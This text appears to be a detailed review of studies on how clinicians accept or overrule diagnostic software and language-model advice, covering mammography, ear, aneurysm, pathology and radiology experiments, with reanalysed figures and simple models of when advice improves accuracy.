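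The reply also relies on the wrong correlation. Discriminating ability is calculated partly from sensitivity, so luck on the cancer cases raises both scores. But strict readers recall fewer women, both with and without cancer, which lowers their sensitivity and raises their specificity. If many of the top scorers are strict, the overall correlation between sensitivity and discriminating ability will be weak even though luck has raised their sensitivity.

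Alberdi and colleagues had already used a better safeguard in their 2008 analysis of the readers' written reports. They calculated each reader's ability and the difficulty of each sign of cancer from both sessions together, so that good luck with CAD counted as much toward a reader's high score as good luck without it. The less able readers, who were the majority, still gained from correct prompts, and the top 10% to 20% still did worse with CAD on signs of moderate difficulty. This makes luck a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. But the analysis covers the same 50 people reading the same films, and the researchers say the harm to the best readers needs further investigation.

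A stricter test would not require new readers. The trial's films came in three sets of 60, so researchers could rank the readers on two sets and measure the effect of CAD on the third. That way, luck in the ranking could not carry over into the result. But each set had so few difficult cancers that the answer might be too uncertain to settle the matter. A larger trial with its groups fixed in advance would be more convincing.

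### Whether the best readers gave way to CAD

If the loss is real, the natural explanation is that skilled readers found difficult cancers, saw that CAD had not marked them and changed their minds. Povyakalo and colleagues favor a similar explanation, that wrong output biased the readers, which agrees with their companion experiments on wrong prompts. According to Alberdi and colleagues, skilled readers would be the most affected because less sensitive readers would probably have missed the difficult cancers anyway. They also cite a study of spelling and grammar checkers in which unflagged errors harmed skilled users more than unskilled ones.

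The figures only partly support the idea that the six more discriminating readers had more to lose. Without CAD, they recalled 40.4% of the difficult cancers, which was not significantly more than the 29.3% recalled by the other 44 readers, who therefore also had plenty of correct decisions to give up. Over all 60 cancers, the six recalled 79% and the others 75%, so much of the difference in discriminating ability must have come from the six recalling fewer healthy women.

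A more serious difficulty is that the results do not clearly link the loss to wrong prompts. If the best readers missed more cancers with CAD because it had failed to mark them, the loss should be concentrated among the wrongly prompted cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues compared the readers' actual decisions separately for correctly and wrongly prompted cancers and found no significant effect in either group. The highly discriminating readers did have a significant loss on interval cancers, of 0.12 (0.01 to 0.22), and CAD had missed more than half of those cancers. With so few decisions, dividing them again left little chance of detecting a difference, so the result does not rule out an effect of wrong prompts.

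But the regression estimates weigh against deference as the explanation, because a reader who misses a correctly prompted cancer cannot have been deferring to the prompt. The largest drop in the chance of recall in any subset, from 70.5% to 27.7%, was for such a cancer. That estimate is unreliable because it lies at the edge of the data, and its confidence intervals are wide. Still, the 2008 analysis, which guarded better against luck, also found that the most able readers did worse on signs of cancer that CAD had correctly marked.

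Other explanations do not require deference. The 2008 analysis suggests that prompts may distract the most able readers. Or these readers may have seen so many false prompts that a mark on a slightly suspicious spot made them less inclined to take the spot seriously. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe how a correct prompt can lose its value when several obviously false ones surround it. They add that checking each prompt takes time and attention, which may leave less of both for the rest of the image. In all these cases, CAD would harm even a skilled reader who had little trust in it, and advice to be more skeptical of the program would not help.

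As is usual in a crossover design, the readers didn't record an opinion before seeing the prompts in the session with CAD, so we can't use the trial to distinguish between these explanations. If they had, the researchers could have counted how many of the 202 hindered decisions had started out as a recall.

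## How often clinicians give up a first diagnosis, and whether experience protects them

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had clinicians diagnose ear images alone and later showed them a program's answers. The study measured how often the clinicians adopted an answer that differed from their first.

### 499 disagreements about ears

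The 13 clinicians were three professors of otology (the medicine of the ear), five senior residents and five junior residents. Each classified 100 images of eardrums as showing chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they judged the same images in a new order, this time with the program's answer on the screen as a label, with no probability or highlighted area. The program was right on 95 of the 100 images.

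The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In 395 of these (79.2%), the clinician's second diagnosis matched the program's, which Yi and colleagues count as accepting its answer. Clinicians were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the program's answer and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. They repeated their first diagnosis in 90 of the 104 rejections and chose the third option in the other 14.

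| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the program | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| First diagnosis differed from the program's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Accepted its answer when they differed | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Right overall with the program | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

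Clinicians accepted the program's diagnosis in 79.2% of the 499 disagreements, which was too seldom for a program this accurate. The study's totals imply that the program was right in about 445 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis was right in about 45, and both were wrong in the few that remain. Clinicians would have been right in almost 90% of these cases if they had always accepted the program's diagnosis, but they were right in 83%. They did have some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they switched to the program's diagnosis in about 85% of the disagreements where it was right, but in only 13 of the roughly 45 where their own was right.

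In total, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. In 33 of those 46 cases, the program displayed the clinician's original, correct diagnosis three months later, but the clinician now chose a wrong one. Copying the program would have prevented these errors, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation between one reading and the next.

That variation, along with three more months of training, probably accounts for some of the 395 acceptances too. The right answer was usually the program's, so the study counted residents who corrected an error on their own as having accepted the program's answer. Clinicians may also have forgotten their answers from three months earlier. In both sessions they typically spent three seconds on an image, which left little time to compare diagnoses.

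The professors accepted the program's answer least often. They had some reason to, because the program was right in about 80% of its disagreements with them, compared with about 90% of its disagreements with the junior residents. But 15 of the professors' 26 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis, and the senior residents' final diagnoses were more accurate than the professors'.

The professors were not especially good at keeping their correct diagnoses either. They changed 15 of 236 to wrong ones (6.4%), compared with 11 of 325 (3.4%) for senior residents and 20 of 272 (7.4%) for junior residents. In some of these cases, a professor had correctly answered "neither" and switched to a disease after seeing the program's answer. There were only three professors, so one person's habits could account for the difference.

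### False advice and experienced readers

The ear program was wrong on just five images, too few to show how well experience protects against bad advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing or inventing wrong advice. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy at all three levels of experience, and that the least experienced radiologists were the most biased.

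Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a sharper divide. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with a commercial program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that half had at least one false mark by the program, mostly on harmless loops or widenings of blood vessels.

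The table shows how the radiologists judged the falsely marked spots. Each group of three gave 30 ratings with the program and 30 without.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without the program | With it | Follow-up MRI recommended without the program | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
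| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The neuroradiologists' number of all-clear ratings stayed the same, and their ratings overall did not differ significantly. Individual ratings may still have changed, since a rise on one scan can offset a fall on another. The residents were easily misled, but their readiness to follow the program also helped them find real aneurysms. They found 69% alone and all of them with the program.

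The setup encouraged readers to trust the program. Before the first session, the researchers showed everyone five scans on which it had been right, and they told readers to look at its marks before the original images. Outside the study, radiologists may follow up a marked spot even if they doubt that it is an aneurysm. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to do so for legal reasons.

### Tumor cells and a 25% threshold

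In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how experts reacted to errors a program actually made, rather than errors invented for the study. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time seeing the program's estimates. The researchers had trained the program on one of the three image collections they used. It was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

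On average, the program brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage. In a fitted model of their final estimates, the weight on their own earlier figure was 0.55 and the weight on the program's was 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, in which a number people have seen influences their answer too much. But a weight near 0.5 is appropriate if the program is as accurate as the expert, so it doesn't establish a bias by itself. Better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved toward the program's figure, though less, when it was further from the truth than their own.

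Direct DNA sequencing requires a tumor cell share of at least 25%, so the researchers also counted how often an expert switched to the program's side of that threshold. This happened in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. The program thus improved the average estimate even though it caused more wrong switches than right ones. This is possible because a large improvement to an estimate near 70% affects the average without crossing the threshold, while a slip from 26% to 24% crosses it but barely changes the average.

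Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 wrong switches divided by all 560 aided estimates. That total includes estimates where the program agreed with the expert or was right, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the program was wrong.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The weight on the program's figure was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 wrong switches in each condition, but the resulting estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

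The more experienced pathologists relied on the program less. On a measure of reliance from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, or by 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15, though only two of the 28 pathologists had under five years. However, the measure counts any change between the two sessions as reliance, even a change away from the program's advice. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees the program's 40% and then says 20% gets a score of 0.33. Experienced pathologists may repeat their estimates more consistently, which would lower their scores even if the program influenced them just as much.

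### Why planted errors don't give the error rate in practice

When researchers include a lot of wrong advice in a study, they measure susceptibility, the chance that a clinician follows advice when it is wrong. The number of errors this causes in a clinic also depends on how often the program is wrong about cases the clinician would have got right.

An experiment by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, shows how much this matters. They asked 47 novice physicians to decide from CT scans whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. The physicians were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Half of the advice was wrong, so their overall accuracy with the program was 72%, and the program seemed to do harm. Jussupow and colleagues then calculated the result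 for a program that is right 90% of the time:

0.9 × 90.5% + 0.1 × 54.5% = 86.9%

If the physicians were just as susceptible, they would now do ten points better with the program than without it. This calculation assumes that people treat each piece of advice the same way even when errors are rare. That is plausible for a short experiment in which the researchers told everyone that the program was 90% accurate, but less certain over years of use, because people may stop checking a program that is almost always right.

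Experiments can also plant errors less often than real software makes them. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. At that rate, a program with the sensitivity (91.2%) and specificity (83.5%) that Kim and colleagues quote from earlier research would raise a false alarm on about 16% of scans, and only about one in ten of the scans it marked would contain an aneurysm. In the experiment, half of the marked scans had only correct marks. Radiologists who saw nine false alarms for every real aneurysm might become more skeptical than the residents in the study, or might order many more needless follow-up scans.

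In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues for related reasons that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from overreliance is. That evidence comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits.

### Diagnoses and risk estimates from language models

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, helps radiologists interpret brain MRI scans. Three junior and three senior radiologists made diagnoses from the written findings of 500 scans. Six weeks later they repeated the task with suggestions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model gave one diagnosis for simple cases and three for difficult ones, along with its reasoning.

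The radiologists changed their diagnosis in 25.6% of cases. Junior radiologists did so in 30.0% of cases and seniors in 21.2%. Most of the changes (81%) were for the better, and the radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%.

These percentages are shares of all cases, so they don't show that juniors yielded more readily when the model's answer contradicted theirs. Juniors make more mistakes, so an accurate model's answers will contradict theirs more often. In the ear study, junior residents adopted a contradicting answer in 38% of all their assessments and professors in 17%, which makes the juniors look more than twice as deferential. When only disagreements are counted, junior residents adopted the model's answer in 80% of them and professors in 66%.

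With the model's help, junior radiologists got no better at recognizing one condition, subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain). The model sometimes mistook it for a different kind of bleeding, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the juniors copied the error. The radiologists had only a written description, so they couldn't check the scan to settle a disagreement.

Dusunceli Atman's team instead used a language model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, to write the cases: 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". The researchers prepared two versions of each report, one with a fitting estimate and one with an estimate that was deliberately wrong, by a median of 41 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each saw one version of every case, chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Ten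 residents were early in their training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| | Fitting estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, right category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early residents, right management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, right category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, right management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

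Results were worst for cancers presented with a falsely low risk estimate. Early residents chose the right management for 48% of these patients, compared with 92% when the estimate was appropriate. The wrong estimates made little difference to advanced residents, who also noticed the errors. Their median trust rating was 1 out of 5 for the wrong estimates and 5 for the appropriate ones, while early residents' median ratings were 3 and 4, respectively. An error of 41 points is easier to spot than most real errors would be, at least for someone who knows what the findings mean.

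Some residents chose the right category but still followed the wrong estimate when deciding what to do. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found this in 18 of the 93 correctly categorized cases with wrong estimates (19.4%). They see it as handing over responsibility, as when a resident recognizes a benign lesion, reads that the risk is high and orders a biopsy to be safe. This resembles the legal worry of the two aneurysm readers, who might order a follow-up scan even if they didn't believe there was an aneurysm.

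The evidence that management is especially vulnerable is weaker than it seems. The researchers report that only 4.3% of evaluations combined a wrong category with the right management. But residents who saw wrong estimates chose the right management in 101 of 150 cases. They categorized 93 cases correctly, and if 18 of those had the wrong management, at least 26 of the 101 must have had the wrong category, or 17% of all 150 cases. The residents also gave no opinion before reading the estimate, so the study can't show that any of them changed their plans because of it.

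### What experience might protect against

Experienced clinicians could make fewer errors with a program for several reasons. They are right more often to begin with, they may trust programs less in general, or they may be better at recognizing when a program is wrong. Only the last would let them reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

The studies of false advice cannot fully separate these explanations. The neuroradiologists found 94% of the aneurysms on their own, so correct marks could hardly help them. A reader who ignored the program would have produced much the same results. The advanced residents' trust ratings are better evidence, because they differed greatly between fitting and wrong estimates. In the ear study, by contrast, the professors' greater independence reduced their accuracy.

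Knowledge of the specific task seems to matter more than years in medicine. The neuroradiologists specialized in the vessels they were examining, and the advanced residents had trained in breast imaging. Years of experience did not reliably predict which radiologists gained from CheXpert, and clinicians with 15 or more years of overall experience gave the palliative care algorithm about the same weight as their juniors. The six best mammogram readers did worse with CAD, and if that loss was real, even skill at the task may not be enough to protect clinicians.

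### What clinicians do when a program contradicts them

Jussupow and colleagues asked their physicians to think aloud while diagnosing three patients: one without advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, the last two in random order. The CT image and a table of lung measurements always supported the right diagnosis, so the physicians had the evidence to catch wrong advice.

The wrong advice contradicted a correct first impression in 36 of 44 cases. In all, 24 of the 44 final diagnoses were right, so at least 12 of the 36 physicians who started out right gave up their diagnosis. The novices who resisted the wrong advice had no more clinical experience than those who followed it. But none had more than about a year, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts.

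When the program contradicted them, physicians questioned both themselves and the program, drawing on either general beliefs or the patient's data. Some remarks expressed general beliefs about the physician or the program. One participant began a thought with "Even though I'm not an expert", and another said it would be stupid not to believe a program that had learned the task. Others looked for the source of the disagreement in the patient's data. One wondered why a measurement of low-density lung tissue should be 0%, and another tried to work out which value had led the program to say COPD. Some tried not to look at the advice, or wanted to ask a human expert.

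Jussupow and colleagues conclude that wrong diagnoses often came from relying on beliefs instead of data, or from too shallow a search for information. On this account, a contradiction is useful when it prompts the physician to re-examine the evidence, but harmful when the physician just weighs the program's reputation against their own, because a novice will usually defer to a program described as 90% accurate.

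In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast-imaging experience each rate 223 breasts on mammograms. Four weeks later, the residents saw each case again, along with their own first rating and a program's assessment. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%) and gave a reason for each change.

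| Reason for the change | Changed ratings | Changes in confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| The program highlighted something overlooked | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in the program over first judgment | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

About a third of the changed ratings therefore came from a finding the resident could check, and another third from trust in the program alone. The residents had good reason to limit that trust, because the program analyzed only two-dimensional mammograms, while they also had tomosynthesis images, which show the breast in thin layers. Of the changed ratings, 60.6% moved closer to the consensus of two expert radiologists and 37.0% moved further away.

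Residents usually changed their ratings in the direction of the program's output. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 ratings and lowered 3, and when it found nothing, they lowered 67 and raised 12. The British mammogram readers similarly took a missing prompt as a reason not to recall a woman, but here the program explicitly reported that it had found nothing.

Residents were also far more likely to change ratings they had been unsure of. They changed about a quarter of the ratings they had given with a confidence of 1 or 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. This is sensible if they were more accurate when they were more confident. It also means that a program influences residents most when they are least able to judge its answer.

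In another 325 readings, residents kept their rating but changed their confidence, and by far the most common reason was trust in the program. Across all readings, confidence rose much more often than it fell. Confidence gained because a program agrees, without another look at the image, is misplaced if the reader and the program have made the same mistake. But Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the cases twice without the program, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the case a second time.

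### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Experience should help clinicians most if they find out what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would discover from patients' recoveries that an AI's labels were wrong. The labels concerned how patients respond to a treatment, not what illness they had, and doctors saw them before forming a view.

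In two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors, each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

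At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
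| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven of them would have recovered with the drug. The doctors rated the drug almost correctly for this group but mistakenly thought it worked better for the others. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but the doctors believed it worked for both groups.

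The doctors' choices made the errors hard to see. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and 11 "less sensitive" patients, of whom about eight recovered. The recovery rates were similar, but a doctor who remembered successes instead of working out rates would have recalled twice as many in the first group. To learn that the drug was useless, a doctor also had to notice how well untreated patients did, and the "highly sensitive" group had only about seven. Consistent with this, doctors who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for them, although the experiments cannot prove that one caused the other.

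Trust in AI does not seem to explain the results. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern of errors in an earlier study of laypeople, so medical training appears to offer little protection on this task. However, the task removed most of what doctors normally use, including the patient's history, other illnesses and any knowledge of how the drug works. The doctors were also not told whether the AI had passed any tests, and they may reasonably have assumed that it had.

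Diagnostic errors can go unnoticed in a similar way. A radiologist who dismisses a suspicious spot because the program didn't mark it orders no biopsy, and may learn of a missed cancer years later or never.

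## Why disagreements decide whether advice improves accuracy

The ear program made clinicians more accurate, while advice in other studies left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Some simple accounting shows how all of this can happen. Take a diagnosis with only two possible answers, and assume for now that clinicians keep their answer whenever the program agrees with it. The advice can then change the result only in disagreements, and in each of those exactly one side is right. If it is the program, a switch turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one. If it is the clinician, a switch does the reverse. So:

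final accuracy = clinician's accuracy + (share of cases where only the program is right × switching rate there) − (share of cases where only the clinician is right × switching rate there)

Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases and a program in 85%, and they disagree in 17%. Cases where they agree affect both accuracy rates equally, so the program's five-point lead must come from the disagreements. The program alone is therefore right in 11% of cases, and the clinician alone in 6%. Both are right in 74% and both are wrong in 9%.

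| Clinician's behavior | Switches when only the program is right | Switches when only the clinician is right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the wrong side | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Switches in half of all disagreements | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Chooses fairly well | 80% | 30% | 87% |
| Chooses perfectly | 100% | 0% | 91% |

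A clinician who chooses fairly well between the two answers gains 8.8 percentage points by switching to correct errors and loses 1.8 by abandoning correct answers, ending up more accurate than either the software or their own unaided judgment. Even perfect choices would give only 91% accuracy, because both answers are wrong in the other 9% of cases.

### Switching more often and choosing better

A clinician who can't tell good advice from bad switches at the same rate in both kinds of disagreement. In the example, their final accuracy is 80% plus the switching rate times five points, so it lies between 80% and 85%. In general, their final accuracy is an average of their own accuracy and the program's, weighted by how often they switch, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the program is less accurate than the clinician, any switching lowers their final accuracy.

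To be more accurate than the program, a clinician has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The clinician who chooses fairly well overrules it in 6.4% of all cases and is right in about two-thirds of those, or 4.2% of all cases.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the chance that someone chooses the program's answer when it differs from their own. Under this definition, the accuracy people lose by relying on the program too little can be separated from what they lose by relying on it in the wrong cases. The clinician who switches to the program's answer in half of all disagreements is 82.5% accurate, 8.5 points below the 91% that perfect choices would give. If they switched just as often, but only when the program was right, they would be 88.5% accurate. They therefore lose six points by switching in the wrong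 cases and another 2.5 by switching too seldom.

Accuracy can also rise merely because people follow advice more often. This happened in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where participants made about 62% of their decisions correctly in the first condition and 67% in the fourth. They did not get detectably better at spotting the advice's errors, and correctly overruled it in 10.9% of trials in the first condition and 8.9% in the fourth. The advice was right in 75% of trials, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

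In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical (two on skin lesions and two on colonoscopy). The program alone was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. The person alone was right in 13%, and people gave up their answer in 20% of those. Multiplying each pair of rates gives a gain in accuracy of 7.1 percentage points and a loss of 2.6, for a net gain of about 4.5. Always copying the program would have gained 8 points.

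People in these datasets could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they switched to the program's answer more often when it was right. But when they overruled the program, they were right only about 43% of the time. These averages cover very different tasks, so a particular group of doctors could be well above or below them.

### Errors that clinician and program share

Two equally accurate programs can differ greatly in how much they could improve a clinician's accuracy. If the errors in the example were independent, the clinician and the program would both be wrong in only 3% of cases (0.20 × 0.15), and always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would give 97% accuracy. At the other extreme, the clinician might also be wrong in every case that the program gets wrong.

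| | Program's errors all shared | The example | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| Only the program right | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| Only the clinician right | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| Accuracy if the clinician always backs the wrong side | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Accuracy if the clinician switches in half of disagreements | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy if the clinician chooses fairly well (80% and 30%) | 84% | 87% | 90% |
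| Accuracy if the clinician chooses perfectly | 85% | 91% | 97% |

When clinicians and software share fewer errors, they disagree more often, so the software's advice can correct more mistakes but also introduce more. The number of shared errors doesn't affect the accuracy of clinicians who can't tell when the software is right. A program that errs on different cases from its users is therefore more useful only to those who can tell when to believe it.

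Even machines rarely make errors independently of one another. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately developed versions of a computer program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, as would be expected when some inputs are harder for every version. The paper also cites a mammography study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

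When a clinician and a diagnostic program are both usually right, they can be wrong on the same cases far more often than chance predicts, and the program could still correct most of the clinician's errors. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the program in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7.1 cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as chance predicts. Even so, the program is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong.

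Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had worked out the mathematics for mammography ten years before the reanalysis of reader skill. They treat reader and CAD as two parts of one system, as engineers do with backup components. If the two search for a cancer separately:

chance that both miss it = program's miss rate × reader's miss rate + covariance

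The covariance is positive when the same cancers are difficult for both. Suppose that half of the cancers are difficult, and that reader and program each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the difficult ones, or 30% overall. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 9% of cancers. But even though neither influences the other, they both miss 1% of the easy cancers and 25% of the difficult ones, or 13% overall, and the covariance is the four-point difference.

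Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would really search independently of CAD, so they built a second model that allows any kind of influence:

reader's miss rate = miss rate when the program succeeds + program's miss rate × t

Here t is how much more often the reader misses a cancer when the program misses it too. The researchers illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures.

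| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Program misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the program succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the program fails | 18% | 90% |
| t | 0.04 | 0.50 |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the program's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers with or without a prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, though only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Even if the program never missed a cancer, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss its correct marks.

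Strigini and colleagues point out that t could be large even if readers ignored every prompt, because a group of "difficult" cancers may include some that both the readers and the program find and others that both miss. They also warn that readers may change their habits as a program improves, so the model is safest for predicting the effect of small changes.

### Evidence that the clinician counts twice

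Clinicians and programs often make the same errors because they share evidence. Agarwal and colleagues explain the mixed results of radiologists reading chest X-rays by suggesting that the radiologists overlook this shared evidence. Two 2026 papers from one research group model what happens when people do so. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap as the share of the program's evidence that the person already has. If a program relies on ten clues and the doctor has noticed seven of them, the overlap is 0.7.

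The person in their model estimates a number and knows how good each source is, but treats the program's evidence as entirely new. The expected squared error is then:

error = 1/T + 2 × overlap × P/T²

P is the precision of the program's evidence, or how informative it is. T is the total precision of the person's background knowledge, the person's own evidence and the program's evidence. The first term is the error if no evidence overlapped, and the second is the extra error from overlap. The table shows results for an overlap of 0.7 when the person's background knowledge and own evidence each have a precision of 1.

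| Precision of the program's evidence | Error of the person alone | Error of the program alone | Error of the person with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 |

The weak program makes the person less accurate, because it adds little new evidence and leads them to count much of the evidence they already had twice. The middle program helps, and the person using it is more accurate than either alone. The strongest program also helps, but it would be more accurate by itself. If less than half of the program's evidence overlaps with the person's, even a weak program helps. With the precisions in the table, if the overlap is above 0.75, the person with the program is never more accurate than both the person alone and the program alone.

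*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, a multiplier on the weight the person gives the program's evidence. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a weak program can do harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2. This threshold is one-half at full trust and three-quarters at a trust of 0.5. Automation neglect, which gives the program's evidence too little weight, can therefore protect people who count evidence twice, but it also makes them underuse good advice.

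Kong and colleagues tested the model on 315 online workers. The workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from one of two older language models, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. When GPT-4o, the stronger of the two language models, disagreed with them, they followed it 70% of the time. A rule that picked the likelier answer, based on the worker's stated confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on that question, would have followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements. The rule would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's own 88.4%.

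With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule did not use. This suggests that people are better at telling good advice from bad when they can examine the reasoning behind it.

The test provides little evidence about the harm from double counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which the model predicts harm, and the data showed that workers did not ignore overlap completely. A radiologist and a program that look at the same X-ray probably share much more of their evidence than the workers and language models did.

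### Who was right about mammograms and fractures

In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), AI was right in most of its disagreements with radiologists. Seventeen radiologists read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. At least a month later, they read them again with FxMammo, a program that highlights suspicious regions and gives each a risk score.

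| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 82.3% | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy with AI | 83.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| Disagreements with AI | 319 of 2,000 | 380 of 2,000 | 838 of 4,500 |
| AI right when they disagreed | 174 (55%) | 238 (63%) | 560 (67%) |

The disagreements seem to come from the second session, because the counts imply the same sensitivity for the program, 79.6%, in all three groups of readers only when the second session's results are used. Radiologists had therefore seen the program's output and overruled it in these disagreements, and all three groups were right less than half the time. By the rule above, the program alone should have been more accurate than any of the groups, and the counts do put its accuracy at about 85%. However, some radiologists may not have known that they were overruling it, because the researchers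 let them choose among several cutoffs for the risk score.

The result also depends on how many women in the set had cancer. The program was right in 80% of the disagreements about women with cancer, while the radiologists were right in 78% of those about women without it. If the consultants and the program performed the same way in a population where 1% of women had cancer, nearly all of their disagreements would concern healthy women, and the consultants would be right in about 81% of them.

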